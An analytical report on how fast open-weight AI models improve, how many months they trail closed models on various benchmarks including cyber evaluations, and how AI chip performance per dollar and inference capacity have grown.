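The rates also depend on which model they start from. Two days after Llama 2-70B came out, Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, a further-trained version that scores 3.2 points higher. Starting from Stable Beluga 2 lowers the rate for the period ending with DeepSeek-V3 from 13.5 to 11.4, and the rate for the whole three years from 14.6 to 13.6.

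The date on which a model counts as open barely changes the long-run rate, but it can change the gain for a single year. Epoch AI dates Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, when Moonshot put it online, but SemiAnalysis gives 27 July, the date Moonshot had promised for the weights. Measured every 18 July, the record open-weight score rose by 11.8 points in the first year and 16.6 in the second. In the third year, it rose by 15.4 points if K3 is included and 10.1 if it is not.

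A line fitted to all 23 records is less sensitive to such choices. It rises 14.0 points a year, or 13.9 without Kimi K3. The line through the other 22 records predicts a score of 155.2 for the day K3 appeared, which is inside K3's interval. So K3 looks like a leap compared with GLM-5.2, which scored about two points below the line, but it is close to the longer trend. The blogger thezvi reached a similar view in *On Kimi K3*, based on a preliminary score that was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models.

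The scores are also uncertain. If the errors in Llama 2-70B's and Kimi K3's scores were independent, the 90% range for the three-year rate would be roughly 13 to 17 points a year. The same method gives roughly 9 to 19 for the period up to DeepSeek-V3 and 13 to 19 for the period after it. The errors are not independent, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, but these ranges are wide enough that the pace could have been constant or could have accelerated greatly at the end of 2024.

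Tuning to benchmarks could inflate the scores of all open models. Epoch AI cites some evidence that open developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. This wouldn't affect the slope if it had always added the same few points, but if the practice has become more common, the true slope is below 14. Thezvi believes K3's benchmark results modestly overstate how good it is in practice. On the other hand, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly for its speed. That continued use would be surprising if the model's scores came mostly from tuning to benchmarks.

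One developer's progress can also be a poor guide to the frontier. Z.ai's ECI scores rose 18 points a year, from 98.2 for ChatGLM2-6B in June 2023 to 152.0 for GLM-5.2, but part of that rise came from building much larger models. ChatGLM2-6B had only six billion parameters and scored well below the best open models of its time.

### What 14 points are worth

According to the ECI curves for the two benchmarks compared earlier, a 14-point rise in ECI multiplies a model's odds of success by about 3 on WeirdML and by about 19 on ARC-AGI, which has a much steeper curve.

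| ECI | Open model near this level | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 20% | 3% |
| 142 | DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 43% | 33% |
| 156 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 70% | 90% |
| 170 | none by September 2026 | 88% | 99% |

These scores are predictions from the fitted curves, and actual results vary around them. The same 14-point gain can raise a model's ARC-AGI score by 57 percentage points or by only 9, depending on where the model starts. Open models' scores on a single benchmark may therefore rise quickly one year and barely change the next, even if their general capability grows at a constant rate.

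When the ECI came out, time horizons (the length of tasks models can complete) doubled with roughly every 5 points. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, so each year the best open model could complete tasks about seven times as long as the year before.

METR's measurements of open models, which Epoch AI lists, match this only roughly. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, had a time horizon of 2.2 minutes. DeepSeek-V3 reached 18 minutes in December 2024, and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 54 minutes in November 2025. Over the whole period, the time horizon grew by a factor of about 9.5 a year, doubling with every 4.5 ECI points. But most of that growth came in the first six months. From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2 Thinking, the time horizon grew by a factor of only about 3.5 a year, doubling with every 8.4 ECI points.

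Open models may have improved faster on benchmarks than on long tasks during 2025, but the long-task measurements are too imprecise to be sure. METR's estimated time horizon is 9 to 34 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 and 25 to 98 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### The 2024 acceleration

The evidence of a speed-up is stronger for open and closed models together. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set an overall ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025, all of them closed. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The top ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

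The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change could have come any time between March 2023 and August 2024. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the record-setting models, a bent trend line beat a straight one 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the test penalised the bent line for its extra flexibility. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve, so the real change may have been gradual. METR's time horizons also show an acceleration, of about 40% in October 2024.

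In September 2026 Epoch AI used a different method. It fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year and the reasoning line 14. In September 2024 the reasoning line is already almost 5 points above the other, so reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster climb. The earlier method didn't allow jumps, which may be one reason its second slope is a little steeper.

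The figure of 6 is low partly because GPT-4 was so good. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. No later model has led for much more than three months. A trend line that starts with an unusually strong model will be flatter than one that starts earlier, like the line in the April 2024 analysis.

Epoch AI still put the newer trend at 14 points a year in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 that month, at the top of the 164 to 174 range that the September fit had predicted, so the frontier may now be moving faster than the trend.

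The same two-line method gives a different picture for open models, if one line covers the 12 records up to DeepSeek-V3 and the other the 11 from DeepSeek-R1 onwards:

| | Rate before | Jump | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models (Epoch AI's fit) | 6 a year | about 5 points | 14 a year |
| Open-weight models | 12.6 a year | about 5 points | 10.4 a year |

Open models' scores also jumped when reasoning models arrived, but they did not rise faster afterwards. The slope fell from 12.6 to 10.4 points a year, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because each slope has a standard error of about one point a year, even without counting uncertainty in the scores. Without Kimi K3, the second slope would be 9.1.

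The open series probably looks steadier mainly because open models had a lot of catching up to do in 2023 and 2024. When Llama 2-70B came out, GPT-4 was about 13 points ahead. By early September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, the best closed model had gained less than 4 points on GPT-4's score, while the best open model had gained more than 15 on Llama 2-70B's and was only one point behind. Open developers were reaching scores that others had already shown were possible. Once the best closed models began to improve quickly, open developers had to keep up with them, and their own pace changed little.

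On this reading, the roughly constant rise of 14 points a year is partly a coincidence. It combines a period of fast catching up, a single large jump and a period in which open models have improved somewhat more slowly than the frontier as a whole. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that faster and slower progress will keep balancing out. Starting from the same score, a line fitted only to the models since DeepSeek-R1 would put the open frontier about 4 points lower after a year than the 14-point trend would.

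### Open leaders on the Intelligence Index

Intelligence Index scores are comparable only within one version. These are some of the open leaders since late 2025:

| Version | Date | Open leader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 67 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GLM-4.7 | 42 |
| 4.0 | early April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 51 |
| 4.0 | late April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 |
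| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 | 44 |
| 4.1 | 18 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 51 |

The November 2025 score of 67 comes from Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025), which put the next two open models, MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at 61 and 57. In August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B led open models with 64, according to an Artificial Analysis statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). That score predates version 3.0 of the index, so comparing it with 67 does not show that open models gained three points that autumn.

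Version 4.0 allows the longest comparison within a single version, because Artificial Analysis also scored older models on it. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the leading open models of April 2026 a score of 54, compared with 22 for the best open model a year earlier, DeepSeek's V3 of March 2025. The top score therefore rose by 32 points, to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. On the ECI, the same DeepSeek model scores 137.1 and Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0, a gain of about 14. The two gains describe the same improvement in different units, so the larger one is not evidence of faster progress.

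The indexes also differ on which open model led at the start of that year. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 was already 2.6 points ahead of the March version of V3, so V3 was not the leader. The two indexes use different tests, and a model strong in mathematics may be weaker at the office work and computer tasks that count for much of the score in version 4.0.

Chinese developers dominate this index too. In April 2026 they made all ten of the highest-scoring open models, and the best from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The top three models each have at least a trillion parameters in total, while Gemma has 31 billion, so the ranking reflects both what companies can build and what they chose to release.

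The open record on version 4.1 was 44 points in Artificial Analysis's launch results. Within two days, GLM-5.2 raised it to 51 (WinBuzzer, *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens*, 2026). Kimi K3 then took the lead in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 scored higher than Kimi K2.6 while writing 21% fewer tokens across all the tests (132 million instead of 166 million), so the improvement didn't come from longer answers.

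Versions 5.0 and 5.0.1 are too recent to show a trend, and their harder tests make scores look low. For example, Raschka recorded 26.0 points for Mistral Large 4, less than half of what Kimi K2 Thinking had scored on version 3.0 a year earlier.

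## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones. On tests with private questions, the lag may be eight to ten months. The estimates vary partly because the lag differs by type of task, but much of the variation comes from how analysts decide that one model has matched another.

### From points to months

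On a chart of scores over time, the vertical distance between the open and closed frontiers is the gap in points on a given day. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is the time since a closed model first exceeded the best open model's score.

In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, 153 days after Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to exceed that score. By 28 May no open model in the table had overtaken Kimi K2.6, so the lag had grown to 191 days. The best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was then 7.8 points ahead.

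The lag between open and closed models grows by a day every day until an open model sets a new record for open models, which shortens it. Epoch AI therefore averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

Epoch AI also allowed for errors in the scores. It resampled its benchmark results at random, so that some counted twice and others not at all, and refitted the index. Repeating this many times gave each model a range of slightly different scores. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples.

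Both scores in each comparison came from the same sample, which matters because the models' errors are partly shared. Kimi K2.6's 90% interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and GPT-5.5 Pro's from 155.8 to 167.5. These intervals overlap, so counting any overlap as a match would have shown no lag.

Under the 5% rule, open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main estimate to exceed the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

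The closed frontier has recently risen about 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8 points, three months longer than the published estimate of four. The 5% rule explains most of that difference. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 1.5 points, an open model that is really 2.5 points behind will still score higher in about 5% of samples, and the frontier takes about two months to rise 2.5 points. Rounding could explain the remaining month, since the frontier would gain 7.5 points in 6.4 months.

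The rule also shortens the measured lag when the data are worse, because a model with few test results has a very uncertain score and can more easily win 5% of the samples. Four months is best read as a cautious lower figure. Six months is the better estimate of how much earlier closed models first had the same score.

For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a shorter lag of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which it rounded to three in its headline. The average gap was 7 points (0 to 14). That analysis also ignored differences that were not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as having caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. Llama 3.1-405B was rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

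The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind. The earlier estimate's uncertainty interval includes four months, and the two averages were calculated differently. In 2025, Epoch AI averaged over score levels that both kinds of model had reached, so each lag ended when an open model reached that level. The 2026 average also includes the days before the next open-model record.

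### One model, several lags

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of tests, as it does for GLM-5.2, the leading open model of June 2026. Four analyses matched it with earlier closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), produced for SemiAnalysis, uses its own set of tests. The other two come from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and its British counterpart, AISI.

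| Analysis | What it tested | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Coding, web research and computer use | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber capability | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
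| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb calculated the lag at release for each of the 23 open models that set a record. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3. These lags are lower than Epoch AI's daily average would be for the same models, because they leave out the time between each model's release and the next record.

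The 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek-V3 is doubtful. On this index, it matched Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. On the ECI, it scored well above Claude 3 Opus, and the first closed models to beat it came out only three and a half months before it. Models from 2023 and 2024 score near the bottom of version 4.1, where small errors can shift a match by months. The chart suggests the lag fell from almost ten months to about three, but the first figure is much less certain than the second.

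Cloutier and colleagues avoided this problem by using different tests for each of three periods. They scaled the scores so that the best result of the period was 100, then averaged them. In the early period, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2-70B scored 39.9. In July 2024, nearly 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release, Llama 3.1-405B became the first open model to pass it. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, after 8.5 months. In the current period of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each period.

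This pattern rests on only three data points, and other reasonable comparisons make it less regular. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on the same agent tests, and open models took six months to pass it. On the ECI, Llama 3-70B was already ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2024. With these two comparisons, the catch-up times still fall, but more slowly, from about 14 months to 8.5 and then 6.

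Open models can also match the first model of a period more easily than they can match the frontier. When the updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already ahead of both. Cloutier and colleagues are also cautious about their own scores. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their agent tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

The cyber results differ mainly by task length. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January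 and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months by October 2026, using a version of the ECI built from cyber tests. The leading open model by then was GLM-5.3. Barry's estimate may differ from AISI's 4 to 7 months only because the tests differ. But the lag may also have grown, because closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. After such a jump, the lag widens until an open model makes the same advance, and AISI had warned that its results for GLM-5.2 did not show whether open models would do so.

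Outside cyber, Epoch AI found a similar lag of about seven months on a benchmark of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

### Public and private benchmarks

Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do, which would make the lag look shorter on those benchmarks than it is.

An independent 2026 analysis compared how far open models trail closed ones on 9 public benchmarks and 8 private ones. It measured about 110 lags, each the number of months between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model doing the same. For most benchmarks, the thresholds were five percentage points apart. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

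Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and almost twice as long, about 8 to 10 months, on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

Faulty hosting might explain part of the difference. People who run private benchmarks often don't want to send their questions to a model's developer, so they use another company's copy of an open model. Some of these copies perform slightly worse because of software errors, which are hard to detect from outside. This would lengthen the lag mostly on private benchmarks. Testers can check for such errors by running the same model with several hosts, but they could still miss a small loss of quality.

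The analysis also has problems unrelated to hosting. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and closed models' developers may have seen some ARC-AGI questions through their own services. Either could have raised closed models' scores and inflated the measured lag on private benchmarks. The public and private benchmarks also test different things. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category, which had the longest lags, were private. Few benchmarks have scores for every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which thresholds had enough coverage to count, and the human analysts overruled it only to include more thresholds.

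The effect of private questions is probably smaller than a factor of two, though it is unlikely to be zero. Even if it were two, doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate would overstate the gap, because the ECI already includes private tests such as FrontierMath and WeirdML.

WeirdML, a benchmark with private tasks, clearly shows a long lag. Its maintainers have tested the main models back to GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a forum post, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the benchmark. In the summer of 2025, 11 months after o1-preview, they still had not matched OpenAI's first reasoning models. The updated DeepSeek-R1 had narrowed the gap, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly matched that model without surpassing it.

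Open models took 4.3 months to match the same advance on some benchmarks, 8.5 months on Cloutier and colleagues' tests and more than 11 months on WeirdML. The post calls its conclusions tentative because there are so few data points. Still, these figures suggest that the measured lag depends on the benchmark as well as the models.

The gap between the best open model and the leader also grew, from 3 points to 12, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, the newest, in October. That version raised the share of the index made up of tests with private questions or answers to 60%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the previous version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It scored 46 on the new one, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

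Privacy was not the only change in version 5.0. Its tasks are also harder, and it gives more weight to long agent work, where AISI had also found a longer lag. Open models don't do badly on every private test. On FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

The 12-point figure also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open before Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The best models with weights already available, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both scored 32 and trailed the leader by 26 points.

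### The forecast that the lag would reach zero

A chart that circulated on Twitter in mid-2026 showed open-weight models' lag behind closed ones on the Intelligence Index shrinking steadily from the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the chart and found that the lag would reach zero around that date.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open and closed models as of 3 December using the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis' scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

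The forecast also fails on the Intelligence Index, the measure it was about. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. The forecast might have looked nearly right if Artificial Analysis had kept its older tests, since the gap in October was only 3 points.

Dborin did not believe the forecast and argued against it. He repeated the calculation for 18 of Artificial Analysis' measures and found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. The main exception was coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other measures it had grown moderately. The headline index had combined rapid catching up in coding with little or none in other fields.

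Forecasting the lag with a straight line is also risky. The lag shrinks only while open models improve faster than closed ones did over the same range of scores. By yaroslavvb's figures, it fell from 9.8 to 3.4 months between December 2024 and June 2026. Open models therefore covered about 24 months of earlier closed progress in about 18 months, roughly 1.4 times as fast. Extending that trend gives a lag of zero in spring 2027, almost four months later than Dborin's line does, although both use the Intelligence Index. Open developers who learn from closed models, including by distillation, also have less to copy as they get closer.

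Raschka's release-day lags do not show a steady decline:

| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was the shortest of the four, but only a week shorter than Llama 3.1-405B's more than two years earlier. These are selected major releases, so they cannot rule out a slow trend. As with the growth rates, the result depends heavily on the starting model.

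All these lags are historical. A lag of 93 days means that closed models had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier. An open model could take more or less time to match Claude Fable 5.2's score after Fable's release. That depends on how hard the newest advances are to reproduce, which nobody can measure until an open model has matched them.

### Closed models missing from the estimates

Every estimate leaves out closed models that outsiders could not test. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Raschka adds that they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag is therefore probably longer if measured by the models developers have built rather than the ones they have released.

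The delay between training a closed model and releasing it can be as long as the measured lag. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They put the delay before Claude Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that training of the underlying Mythos model ended in mid-February 2026. Adding 114 days to Epoch AI's four-month lag would make almost eight months, but the true correction should be smaller because open developers also wait before releasing their models.

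The later of these two delays is about half the earlier one, so there is no sign here that longer safety testing at closed companies has made open models seem to catch up faster, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The right measure of the lag depends on its use. A forecaster comparing the companies' research needs to count unreleased models, but for defenders who want to use a closed model to prepare, the lag starts only when its developer gives them access.

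## How fast AI hardware improves

The computing performance of AI chips per dollar grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. This figure counts only peak arithmetic, the most calculations a chip could do in ideal conditions. Running AI agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Hardware seems to have improved a good deal faster at running agents, but the evidence covers only one year.

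### What a dollar buys

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by the total amount buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip × units sold) / Σ (price of each chip × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 types of chip and measures spending in constant 2025 dollars. The average is weighted by spending, so chips that account for little of it hardly affect the result. For example, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, but the TPU v6e made up less than 3% of spending at the end of 2025.

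"Performance" here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same rating either way, so manufacturers can't raise the rating just by switching to shorter numbers.

Putting Epoch AI's quarterly data through the formula gives these averages. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100's.

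| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6% a year. Buyers spent most of their money on H100s and the closely related H200, and the H100's price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, that move was mostly over, and average price-performance was only about 2% higher than in the previous quarter.

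The 49% is therefore the slope of a straight line drawn through one large jump. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, which means doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the twelve quarters contain only one complete change of chip generation. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40% a year. The next jump depends on Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

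The prices are also approximate. Epoch AI uses one typical price for each chip except the H100, but real prices vary with the customer and order size. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

Rahman (2024), also writing for Epoch AI, gave a much slower rate of around 30% a year in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still says that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. Over three years, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 2.2 at 30% a year and 3.3 at 49%.

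Much of the difference probably comes from the periods covered. A trend over more than a decade averages across several generations of chips, while the new estimate covers less than three years and includes the whole jump to Blackwell chips. The new estimate is also based on the chips buyers bought, rather than on leading chips as they came out.

The definition of price also changed. An earlier Epoch AI analysis divided the price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server by eight and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index. The new estimate counts only the price of the chip and adjusts with consumer prices. If servers and networking now make up a larger share of a system's cost, which seems likely for racks that link 72 chips, the new rate overstates how fast complete systems improve relative to their price.

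The rate of improvement calculated from two chips depends on which chips are compared. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016. Over roughly nine years, that is 49% a year, the same as the new estimate. But Epoch AI also reports that the 2022 H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which works out to 60% a year.

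Estimates of how fast speed per chip grows also depend on which number formats analysts count. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman) counts only 16-bit operations and finds growth of 36% a year. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives about 60% a year since 2015. Epoch AI has also put growth in raw operations at only 20% a year, excluding gains from shorter number formats and from circuits added for AI arithmetic.

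Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with roughly doubles its speed. Common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so this change alone could have made chips four to eight times as fast. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten the numbers further. Extending the 60% trend assumes that this gain will continue, which is a reason to prefer a measure that adjusts for the length of the numbers.

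Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* avoids the problem by always counting 32-bit operations, but developers now mostly train models with numbers that have fewer bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, with a doubling time of 1.08 years, but that law describes only speed, not price.

### Why peak arithmetic is a poor guide to inference

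Each second, an H100 can read roughly 3 terabytes of memory and do roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 30 gigabytes. If the model uses every parameter for every token, the chip needs 10 milliseconds per token to read the parameters but only 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, which is about two operations per parameter, or 60 billion in all. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle over 99% of the time, and a new chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory would run the model no faster.

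Companies that serve many users get around this by answering many requests at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. But each user then waits longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard hardware tests. With five requests at a time, a system of Nvidia's new Rubin generation produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. The measured speed of the hardware therefore depends on how fast each user's response must be.

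Memory matters more when models run as agents. For each conversation, the system stores intermediate results for all the text so far, known as the KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new token. An agent working on a large software project builds up a very long text. SemiAnalysis explains that these caches fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move them to slower memory or disks and route each conversation to a machine that already holds its cache.

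More memory per chip has a surprisingly large effect on capacity. If eight chips with 80 gigabytes each hold a 560-gigabyte model, 80 gigabytes remain for all the users' caches. Doubling the memory per chip increases that space to 720 gigabytes, nine times as much. The number of long conversations the machine can handle at once might then rise much more than its memory or arithmetic speed.

Storage outside the chips can also raise output. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one eight-chip server with 512 active coding sessions. Adding a shared store for old caches raised output to 3.7 times its previous level on the same chips. Without the store, 60% of the work of reading input was repeated. WEKA has a commercial interest in this result, but it shows that users can't work out an agent's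 running cost from the chip's specification alone.

No single memory measure solves the problem either. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance of arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity that agents need varies substantially with the task and the model's design. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data in *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. But that total counts only separate memory modules, so it excludes chips from Groq, which builds memory into the processor itself. Groq's memory moves data roughly 15 times as fast as the memory in Nvidia's B200.

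### The Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index expresses a chip's capacity as a multiple of the GB300's. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates the GB300 at about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent workloads, although the GB300 does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

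Communication between chips accounts for part of the gap. Chips working together on one model constantly exchange data, which moves much faster within a linked group than between groups. Each GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a very similar Blackwell chip in a group of eight.

The index is an estimate of what systems could do, and actual tests can check it. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a public benchmark that replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, including their pauses and helper agents, on real hardware for at least 15 minutes. The benchmark reports tokens per second, energy per token and cost per million tokens. Because it runs the same open-weight models on chips from the A100 to the Rubin generation, it can help separate hardware gains from model gains, although the software that runs the models also changes.

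Chip makers' own figures need more caution. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's measurement that its Rubin racks process up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB300 racks on agent workloads. The 30-fold figure applies to the most favourable conditions. At a response speed that GB300 racks can barely reach, their output falls close to zero, so the ratio can become very large.

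### More chips and better chips

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Dividing the first by the second removes that growth and shows that agent capacity per unit of 8-bit computing capacity grew about 1.8-fold.

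Much of that gain could come from replacing one generation of chips with the next. On the index, a GB300 has ten times the agent capacity of an H100 per unit of arithmetic. If GB300s' share of the world's AI arithmetic rose from 50% to 90%, with H100s supplying the rest, average capacity per unit of arithmetic would rise 1.65-fold. The real mix of chips is more complicated than this example. Gains of this kind stop once the old chips are a small minority, unless the next generation brings another.

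If arithmetic per dollar kept growing at 49% that year, agent capacity per dollar grew very roughly two- to threefold. The choice of rate greatly affects any estimate of how much models have improved. In the earlier example, where the price falls to a quarter in a year, dividing out hardware growth of 2.6 times instead of 1.5 shrinks the part that hardware doesn't explain from a factor of 2.7 to 1.5. The higher rate is a poor choice for short chats or small models on one chip, because Li's figure is for agents.

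*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which has the best breakdown of this growth, found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. If performance per chip also grew 1.6-fold in the year Li studied, the number of chips grew about 1.6-fold and agent capacity per chip grew about 2.8-fold.

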